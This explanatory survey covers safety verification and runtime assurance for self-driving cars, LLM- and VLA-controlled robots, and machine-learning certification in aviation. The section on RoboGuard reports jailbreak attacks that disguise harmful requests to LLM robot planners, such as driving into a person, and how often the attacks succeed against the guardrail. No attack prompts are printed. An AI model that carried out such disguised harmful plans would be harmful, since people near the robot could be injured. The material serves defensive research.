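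The older trajectory is still safe because it already allowed for everything other road users could lawfully do. The black-box Simplex design relies on the same reasoning when it falls back on a stored list of commands. In both designs, the planner may be a neural network or may be wrong. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* explains that the calculation is fast enough because it uses simplified, over-approximate models of other road users. The software calculates three to six seconds ahead.

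### Trials on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek made 127 test runs with a BMW 7-series at a closed site in August 2018. The obstacles were foam dummies or existed only in the car's software. In some runs, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam vehicle, and the safety layer stopped the car just in front of it. When a simulated car cut in and braked hard, the safety layer braked in one run. In another, where the gap was shorter and the shoulder was available, it swerved onto the shoulder.

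The harder scenarios used traffic recorded in and around Munich, which the software processed afterwards:

- Left turn: the car planned to turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the software could not rule out a collision, so the fail-safe trajectory held the car at the junction. After a cyclist had passed, the software verified the turn and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.
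- Lane change: a car approaching in the left lane did not yet owe the automated car a safe distance and might have accelerated to the speed limit. The fail-safe trajectory therefore led back into the right lane, where the car behind did owe it that distance. The automated car never needed this escape and completed its lane change.
- Jaywalker: a pedestrian looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed in front of the car. The fail-safe trajectory slowed the car in time.

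Pek repeated the left-turn and jaywalker tests with a planner that ignored all other road users. The layer still prevented collisions by intervening more often. In the jaywalker test, the car even averaged 6.4 metres per second, compared with 6.1 with a sensible planner.

To find out how often the layer would intervene needlessly, Pek recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route. The software treated the driver's current input as the plan. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed, and Pek examined each failure.

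| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | false alarm |
| Optimisation program failed | 14 | false alarm |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | false alarm |

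By this count, 54 of the 101 interventions would have been unnecessary. The 18 cases of uncertain data are debatable, since the car was not necessarily in danger. The 101 failed checks were also less disruptive than the number suggests, because the software made almost five checks a second and one situation could fail several in a row. Pek reports no case in which the layer classed an unsafe situation as safe, but this follows from defining a safe situation as one that meets the specification. Leaving out right-of-way rules caused false alarms rather than accidents because it only enlarges the reachable sets.

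In a driving simulator, 31 people compared an ordinary adaptive cruise control with one supervised by the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the supervised version in four of five scenarios. But the ordinary version did not account for vehicles cutting in, while the supervised one received information about them, so the study does not isolate the effect of verification.

### When others break the rules

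RSS and set-based verification both offer a guarantee that the car will not cause an accident. If every road user followed RSS, no accidents would occur within the model. If another road user breaks the rules, neither method guarantees that the car will avoid a crash.

Cars that keep the safe following distance can still collide if one of the formula's assumptions is violated. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second with the safe gap of 40.4 metres, and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8. It stops 5 metres earlier than the formula allows for, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. If the rear car held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would stop less than half a metre behind the front car. Caution in one assumption can therefore make up for an error in another, but the proof does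 not guarantee that it will.

A more cautious model would allow for people who break the rules. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from the car's path and could step out at 2 metres per second, and the car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car is guaranteed not to drive into the pedestrian only if it is travelling at 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h) or less. At higher speeds, there are some positions from which it can neither stop in time nor get past before the pedestrian is in front of it. A car that allowed for this everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

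Pek's software normally assumes that pedestrians do not cross in front of passing cars, because that is illegal. In the jaywalker scenario, the researchers removed this assumption for the man with the phone before he stepped out. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove it. The guarantee would then depend on that module recognising in time who is about to break the law, even though verification was supposed to make such learned judgements unnecessary.

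The legal assumptions also make the reachable sets much smaller. When a vehicle left the mapped road for a car park, the software could no longer restrict it to particular lanes and included every movement it was physically capable of. The vehicle's reachable set soon covered the automated car's own position, causing the seven false alarms in the table.

### Simulated failures on a real track

Falsification finds failures in simulation, and whether they would also happen on the road depends on the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software.

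The simulations ran in a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. A program in the scenario language Scenic varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The specification required more than 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian at all times. The car violated it in 2% of 1,294 simulations.

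The group then chose seven cases and ran them on the track 23 times in total, with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Runs that violated the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginally safe (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests, because testing 1,294 cases on the track would have been impractical. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. But with only eight runs of the unsafe cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of simulated failures that recur on the track is wide, from about 25% to 91%.

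The one violation in a supposedly safe case is more worrying. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in one of the two clearly safe cases. On the track, the distance fell to 1.94 metres. The group had classed the case as marginal because similar cases failed, and those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the causes of the six violations. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going first, so better perception alone would not have prevented most of the violations.

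Some of the difference between track and simulator arose because somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The group fed the timings from several track runs back into the simulator. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines errors in place (in metres) and time (in seconds). Repeated simulations of the same case differed from one another by 1 to 4, because Apollo did not always behave the same way. If the difference between simulated and real paths were small enough, engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road, but Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough.

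*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) presents a way to generate such tests from scenarios written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing traffic situations. The method combines logic programming with motion planning and runtime monitoring.

### How robotaxi operators argue for safety

Companies that carry passengers without a driver rely heavily on their vehicles' driving records as evidence of safety. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called such a statistical approach "naive at best". They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer. That target is one fatal accident per billion hours, or per 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Driving 30 billion miles without a fatal accident would prove little, because a fleet that only just met the target would have a 37%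 chance of doing so. For 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 90 billion miles without one.

They add that any change to the planning software restarts the count, and that miles on empty roads reveal little. Simulation does not solve the problem either. Suppose engineers have checked a simulator against the behaviour of one version of the software, and a new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model that confusion, because the old version never caused it.

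These objections are strongest for deaths, which are rare. Injuries are much more common, so an operator can measure their rate over far fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the driverless journeys of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, up to January 2025. It compares crashes reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, with human crash rates for similar roads in the same places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. Its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower.

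This is strong evidence about the service as it operated then, and the study passed peer review. However, Waymo employees wrote it, and they had to estimate how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. The data also combine miles driven by several versions of the software. Finally, 56.7 million miles is too few to support a conclusion about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about an even chance of covering that distance without one.

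Waymo relies on more than crash rates. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes the company's assurance case, which combines evidence about the vehicle, the driving software and how the company runs its service. RSS contributes a different kind of evidence, in the form of published proofs about its rules. Mobileye builds RSS into its own automated driving systems, but the proofs do not cover the code or sensors that apply the rules.

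In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to update its software because some of its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA had begun investigating the problem in October. Crash statistics can easily miss this fault because passing a stopped bus usually injures nobody, so a fleet could do it regularly and still have an excellent injury record. A verifier or a simulation could look for violations before any child was at risk, but only if the formal specification φ included the rule about school buses.

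### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

The two driving methods prove theorems about models of traffic. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that all formal verification is limited in this way, because a proof applies to the world only as far as its model and the measurements behind it are accurate, and nobody can prove that they are. The gap between model and reality is small for a computer chip, because engineers build the chip to behave like its model. People, cities and living bodies were not built to match a model, and nobody can measure their present state precisely enough to predict what they will do. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. More computing power or a better prover would not change this, because neither would supply the missing knowledge of the world.

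A proof can also give false confidence. Anyone can check a mathematical proof on a laptop, but to check that it applies to a particular car, somebody has to inspect the brakes, the sensors and the road, and keep inspecting them as they change.

Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues (2024) defend a more optimistic view in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published a few months before Dickson's essay. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. They accept that no model is exact, but an over-approximate one can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is incomplete, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. While the system operates, monitors compare the model with what happens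 and switch to a safe fallback if the two differ.

On this view, proofs and tests both depend on assumptions, but a proof lists them, so engineers can check them with measurements and regulators can debate them. The assumptions behind a test, such as that tomorrow's traffic will resemble the test traffic, often remain unstated. The fact that proofs have assumptions is therefore no reason to prefer testing. Engineers already trust calculations about bridges and aircraft, although their models of steel and air are approximate.

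Braking is a favourable case for guaranteed safe AI. A few numbers describe how a car slows down, engineers can measure them with a margin, and the prediction has to hold for only a few seconds. This is the kind of short-term approximation that Dickson concedes. An assumed limit on how hard the driver in front will brake is less reliable, because it is partly a convention about what one may expect of other people. A monitor can detect that the driver has exceeded this limit only after it happens, when the gap may be too short for any fallback to prevent a collision. Engineers can avoid this by assuming harder braking from the start, which in the example adds 5 metres to the following distance.

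Engineers cannot add a similar margin for a network that fails to detect a pedestrian for a second, as Apollo did before its collision on the track. They would have to assume that an undetected person might be standing anywhere in the road ahead, and then the car could never move. So they have to assume some limit on how often the network misses people, and the evidence for that limit comes from test data.

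## Robots directed by language and vision models

A general-purpose robot takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the sugar cube in the cup", and works out from camera images how to follow it. Engineers build such robots in two main ways. In one, a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, writes a plan as a list of commands like "go to the kitchen" and "inspect the sink", which conventional software carries out. In the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA) converts the instruction and the images directly into movements of the arm and gripper.

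Some robots combine a planning model with a vision-language-action model (VLA). In April 2026, Google DeepMind released the planning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to developers (Google DeepMind, 2026). It can call a VLA as one of its tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026).

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the stages in which developers train a VLA. The model learns first from images and text on the web, then from recorded robot demonstrations. Some developers add a stage that rewards the behaviour people prefer, as they do for chatbots. This stage is harder with robots, because trials on real machines are expensive and an unsafe trial can injure somebody.

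### Large networks and open-ended tasks

These networks are far beyond what verifiers can handle. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that robotics researchers use to interpret camera images, has about 8 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The VLA π0.5, which many safety studies use, also runs part of its network ten times to refine each batch of movements, so a verifier would have to carry its bounds through all ten passes.

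Even a much better verifier would need a specification φ, and a general-purpose robot has no fixed one. The robot must touch a glass when somebody asks for it, but the same glass becomes an obstacle when somebody asks for the plate beside it. Researchers have therefore turned to runtime assurance, with software writing the specification while the robot works.

### From general rules to temporal logic

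*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which checks an LLM's plans before the robot carries them out. The designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", and a description of the robot's commands. The robot supplies a map that lists regions and objects, the routes between regions, and the region from which the robot can reach each object.

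RoboGuard turns the rules into constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already used such constraints on LLM-driven robots. Ravichandran and colleagues note that earlier methods typically needed a person to write out every constraint, which is impractical when the robot doesn't know in advance what it will find. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (!), "and" (&) and "if … then" (→):

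| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | always | G(!goto(aisle2)): the robot never goes to aisle 2 |
| F | now or at some later step | F(goto(charger)): the robot goes to its charger at some point |
| X | at the next step | X(inspect(box4)): the next command is to inspect box 4 |
| U | until | !goto(bay) U inspect(door): the robot stays out of the bay until it inspects the door |

Suppose a warehouse robot has to check a pallet in aisle 1 for damage, and somebody is working in aisle 2. The LLM plans three commands: goto(aisle2), goto(aisle1), inspect(pallet3). RoboGuard handles the plan in these steps:

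1. A second LLM receives the rules, the list of commands and the map, but never the user's words. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes constraints. Because of the person, it writes G(!goto(aisle2)).
2. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and" to form φ.
3. A program converts φ into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For this constraint, the automaton starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to a rejecting one if it reads goto(aisle2).
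4. The program feeds the plan into the automaton one command at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Here the first command puts it in the rejecting state, so the plan fails.
5. RoboGuard replaces the failed plan with φ itself, so the robot may do only what the constraints allow.

In its last step, the published algorithm either keeps a plan unchanged or replaces it entirely with φ, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe this step as following the user's wishes as closely as safety permits. When φ consists only of prohibitions, a robot can satisfy it by standing still. The warehouse robot would reach the pallet only if the planner then proposed a route that avoided aisle 2.

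RoboGuard has a proof that its output always satisfies the specification φ, whatever the planner proposes. Like SOTER's theorem, the proof treats the untrusted component as a black box. But an LLM writes φ, whereas people wrote SOTER's safe set, and the proof doesn't show that φ expresses what the designer meant.

### Tests with harmful requests

The planner and the constraint writer both used the LLM GPT-4o. The test set had seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including driving into a person and blocking an emergency exit, each phrased in ten ways. The group tried all 70 requests on three kinds of simulated map, for 210 trials per method. Some methods used jailbreaking, which here means disguising the request to get round the planner's safety training.

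| Request | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | Harmful plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| In a fixed disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated attack, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated attack that sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Automated attack that sees RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

Since the same model filled both roles, the improvement probably came from keeping the user's text away from the constraint writer and giving it a narrower task. In an office building, the automated attack succeeded 4.3% of the time. This rose to 12.8% when the constraint writer no longer reasoned step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random, even though the theorem holds equally for all three versions.

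On a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, the automated attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. That bound assumes independent attempts, but these were not fully independent because they rephrased the same seven behaviours. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true rate of needless refusals could still be as high as 26%.

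### A satisfied constraint that fails to protect

The program enforces φ exactly, so the remaining failures came from missing or incorrect constraints. For example, some simulated scenes required the LLM to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

Another kind of error appears in one of the published examples, which was otherwise a success. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, the LLM reasoned that it must leave immediately, and wrote

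G(goto(doorway) → F(!goto(doorway))).

F allows any delay, so the formula is weaker than the stated reason requires. The formula also refers to commands, not the robot's position. Suppose the plan is to go to the doorway and then answer the user's question. The second command is not goto(doorway), so the plan satisfies the formula even though the robot stays in the doorway. Replacing F with X wouldn't help, because the answer is already the next command. The formula would have to require a command that takes the robot to another region.

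The warehouse constraint has a similar gap. If the planner drops the first command and proposes only goto(aisle1) and inspect(pallet3), the plan satisfies φ. But goto finds the most efficient route, and if that route runs through aisle 2, the robot still drives past the worker unless the navigation software also receives the constraint.

φ also depends on the map. In one test on the Jackal, the map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint about them and let the robot explore. Once the robot's vision software added a person, RoboGuard wrote one and blocked the plan to collide with them. If the software had missed the person, the constraint would never have existed. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that LTL may not suit tasks in which the robot's motion is critical to safety. A constraint on regions says nothing about braking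 distance.

### Safety filters for robot arms

A VLA produces a stream of small movements rather than a list of commands that can be checked, so its protection has to work on the movements themselves. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a safety filter called AEGIS to π0.5. The filter uses a control barrier function like those for the quadrotor. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to name the most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper, and the filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

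Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the model names the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Their software can break the second condition because it discards the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre to remove measurement errors. If 150 of 1,000 measured points on a saucepan lie on its handle, the 200 discarded points would probably include most of those on the handle, and the gripper could hit the handle without the ellipsoids touching.

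AEGIS was tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks with everyday objects as obstacles, each task in two arrangements. With AEGIS, collisions fell from 83% of runs to 31%. Task success rose from 58% to 68%, partly because the arm without AEGIS often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it needed.

AEGIS measures the obstacle only once, so it cannot follow one that moves. The method in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates obstacle positions at every step. Park and colleagues found a small part of π0.5 whose activity shows which object the arm is approaching. Their filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, it treats the whole scene as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, their filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 27%, averaged over four groups of tasks, while a filter that used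 fixed positions reduced it only to 71%. With still obstacles, the fixed filter did better, at 21% against 27%, but it had exact positions from the simulator. Park and colleagues simplified the barrier condition and call the result a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

Both filters protect only the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle with a camera. The filter was tested in simulation and in 32 runs on a real SO-101 arm, in which a person carried a bottle or box across the arm's path.

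| Filter and test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated, still obstacles | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |
| Park and colleagues, simulated, moving obstacles | 76% | 27% | 69% | 69% |
| Agarwal, simulated, mostly moving obstacles | 66% | 27% | 63% | 61% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

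The rows are not directly comparable. In Agarwal's simulations, a collision is any disturbance that shifts the obstacle by more than a millimetre, even if the arm never touches it. When only contact is counted, collisions fell from 54% to 13%. The real runs are few, but their results are in the same direction as those from the simulations.

### Guarding the wrong object

In six of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name. Suppose the obstacle is a glass bottle and the model names a carton next to it. The detector finds the carton correctly, and the software fits an accurate ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps the arm clear of the carton, but the arm knocks over the bottle. The filter's own records would show no problem, because its barrier function h never falls below zero. The errors were not visible in the overall collision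 rate either, which was 22.4% with both the model's names and corrected ones.

Errors like this explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. In the same test condition, Agarwal also gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator. The arm still collided in 18.4% of runs, compared with 46.0% without a filter. Hu and colleagues attributed their remaining collisions to perception and unprotected parts of the arm rather than the control logic. Agarwal's result suggests better perception alone would not remove most of them.

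The proof behind such filters assumes a still obstacle, continuous control and exact knowledge of how the arm moves. Agarwal's filter acts 20 times a second, only approximates the motion of the wrist and forearm, and doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm. If no movement satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the VLA's original command, so the arm loses protection when it has the least room to move. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm instead, which is safer when the obstacle is still but can leave the arm in the path of a moving one. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

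Filters can also make a task harder by pushing the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data. On the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54% to 46% with AEGIS. In one of Agarwal's comparisons, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 22%.

### Training with safety constraints

Developers can instead train the VLA to avoid danger. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, rewards the robot for finishing its task and subtracts a penalty for unsafe events. The training program adjusts the penalty until those events average no more than a set limit per task. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows individual failures. For example, a robot that hits something once in every ten tasks meets a limit of 0.1 collisions per task.

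*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the single penalty with a learned version of V, the value that marked the edge of the quadrotor's safe set. A separate network takes the camera image and a proposed action and estimates the smallest safety margin along the best path from there. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, the VLA learns only from its task reward. Elsewhere it learns only to increase the margin. Unlike the quadrotor's V, this one is learned from sampled experience and does not account for the worst case.

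The margins are estimates from a learned model. For two of the five benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B rates each camera image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple statistical formula then calibrates the ratings, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. Averaged over the five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its task success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Tayal and Nambi report safety only as a measured result, because the learned estimate of V contains errors. The finished robot has no runtime shield to override a dangerous movement.

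Training also needs examples of danger, which are hard to collect on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a network that predicts future video from the robot's actions, so the VLA can make mistakes in predicted scenes. What the VLA learns about collisions depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### What robot makers report

Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety. The model reasons about safety before it acts, and separate low-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions. The upper layer deals with semantic safety, the many commonsense rules of living among people, such as not leaving a knife within a child's reach. Nobody could write all of these rules down as φ, so the company tests the model's grasp of them with a benchmark called ASIMOV, which draws some of its questions from hospital injury reports. The score is the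 share of answers that match human judgement.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also tested whether written rules improve the answers. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human judgement 89.7% of the time without rules, 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and 94.7% with rules that Gemini had generated.

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds video and questions about a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models perform differently on text than on images and video, have trouble respecting a robot's physical limits, and usually do worse when they are small or have little time to compute. The developers hope that closing these gaps will let AI systems meet industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail.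 For a function in continuous use, its lowest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A robot that made one safety judgement an hour and was right 94.7% of the time would make a mistake about every 19 hours. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but the gap between 19 hours and 100,000 is still very large.

None of these descriptions includes a formal guarantee. The first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report says its tests provide "some initial assurances". Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind published a separate report on safety evaluations alongside Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to the references in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots.

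Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, announced a safety centre in 2025. Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots* reports that the centre will test stability, navigation and the detection of people. At the time, humanoids had no equivalent of the emergency stop button on industrial machines, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. Adding one is hard because cutting the power stops a fixed arm but can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. In 2026, *ARC* still listed the international safety standard for robots that have to keep their balance as a committee draft.

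## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

Before an airliner can enter service, a regulator has to certify its design, including the software. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept the same standard for airborne software, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe.

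Engineers first work out the worst that could happen if each function failed. The severity of that outcome sets the software's design assurance level, from A to E, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce. Part of that evidence is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage the tests must reach |
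|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | every statement and decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | hazardous | every statement and every decision |
| C | major | every statement |
| D | minor | none |
| E | no effect on safety | none |

Developers write requirements, turn them into code and test the code against them. At the stricter levels they also record which code implements which requirement, so that an auditor can trace the links in either direction. The warehouse cart, for example, might be required to brake if the wall is within 2.4 metres or the distance sensor reports a fault. Level B requires two tests of this decision, one in which the cart brakes and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires three, because the tests must show that each condition triggers the brakes by itself.

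Coverage also helps to find code that no requirement calls for. If tests based on the requirements never run a certain line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain where this method fails for neural networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which a human reader cannot interpret. Its developers can state that it must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead, but an auditor cannot find the parameters that implement this requirement.

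Coverage is also less useful for a neural network, because the network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can reach 100%. TaxiNet's developers could have met the coverage target with one morning image without discovering that afternoon shadows caused errors.

Statistical testing cannot easily supply the missing evidence at the highest levels of criticality. For large aircraft, regulators expect a major failure less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion. Demonstrating even the rate for major failures with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Testing alone could not realistically demonstrate the rate for catastrophic failures, which matches Mobileye's target for fatal accidents. For conventional software, DO-178C sets no failure rate and relies instead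 on the rigour of the development process.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), an international committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE reviewed existing standards and outlined what a new one would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee concluded that traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own.

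### Certifying the parts around the network

Runtime assurance lets engineers keep the conventional chain for the parts that matter most. ASTM International, another standards body, published a runtime assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. It originally covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems generally. By then, Auto GCAS had been in service for several years.

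F3269 deals with "complex functions", which developers cannot assure by conventional means. A learned controller is one example. Developers instead apply conventional assurance to the parts around the function: a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. People write these parts, so developers can trace each requirement to code and test it.

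This can also reduce the evidence that the learned part needs. ARP4754, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, lets engineers consider independence between components when they assign levels. If a wrong steering command could destroy the aircraft, but an independent monitor and backup meet level A, the learned controller may need to meet only level C. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that no single fault can make both the controller and its monitor fail. In the Collins taxiing design, the GPS monitor would support that argument better than the vision monitor, because darkness could affect both the vision monitor and TaxiNet.

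F3269 is a voluntary standard, so an applicant still needs the regulator's agreement to use it for a particular aircraft.

### Assuring the learning process

EASA's guidance tries to replace the missing link between requirement and code with evidence about how the network came to behave as it does. It calls this learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new data and under disturbances. For a network like TaxiNet, the work would go roughly as follows:

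1. State how accurate the estimates must be and define the operational design domain, for example dry runways in daylight.
2. Collect and label images that cover this domain, check them for gaps and errors, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network, recording the data, settings and software behind each version.
4. Measure its performance on independent images, test its resistance to small disturbances and calculate a bound on its errors with new images.
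5. Convert the network for the onboard computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Verify the software, the hardware and the complete system by conventional methods.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, with design going down one side and testing going up the other. Learning adds a second V, so EASA calls the combined process W-shaped.

Step 4 requires a number for how well the network generalises. Suppose it makes an unacceptable error on 1% of 10,000 independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that its error rate on new images is below about 2.2%. As with the conformal bounds for TaxiNet, this assumes new images come from the same source as the test images.

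Step 2 is therefore crucial, and no formula can complete it. Better coverage of the runway would have revealed TaxiNet's trouble with crossings. The aircraft's moving shadow would have been harder to catch, because the developers had to recognise it as a condition worth covering. Learning assurance requires developers to look for such gaps and document the search, but it can't show that they thought of everything.

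EASA initially accepts only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and it accepts no learned components at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance methods. If developers later change the onboard computer, they must analyse which evidence they need to produce again.

EASA has a separate scale for the role of AI, numbered from 0 to 3. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with one and may act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warned that a person placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts and means of overriding the system.

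### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed regulatory material on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Its consultation page describes detailed specifications for the aviation fields named in the act, which EASA hopes to extend to other fields later. A second proposal is meant to fit this general framework into the rules for each field. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that this second proposal would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the rulemaking in September 2026.

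The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It follows the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, it was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to its slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the target as the end of 2026.

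| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | published March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | EASA |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | published June 2026 for comment | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | EASA |
| EASA's first proposed specifications | comments closed in March 2026, responses pending | systems that assist people or cooperate with them | AVweb |
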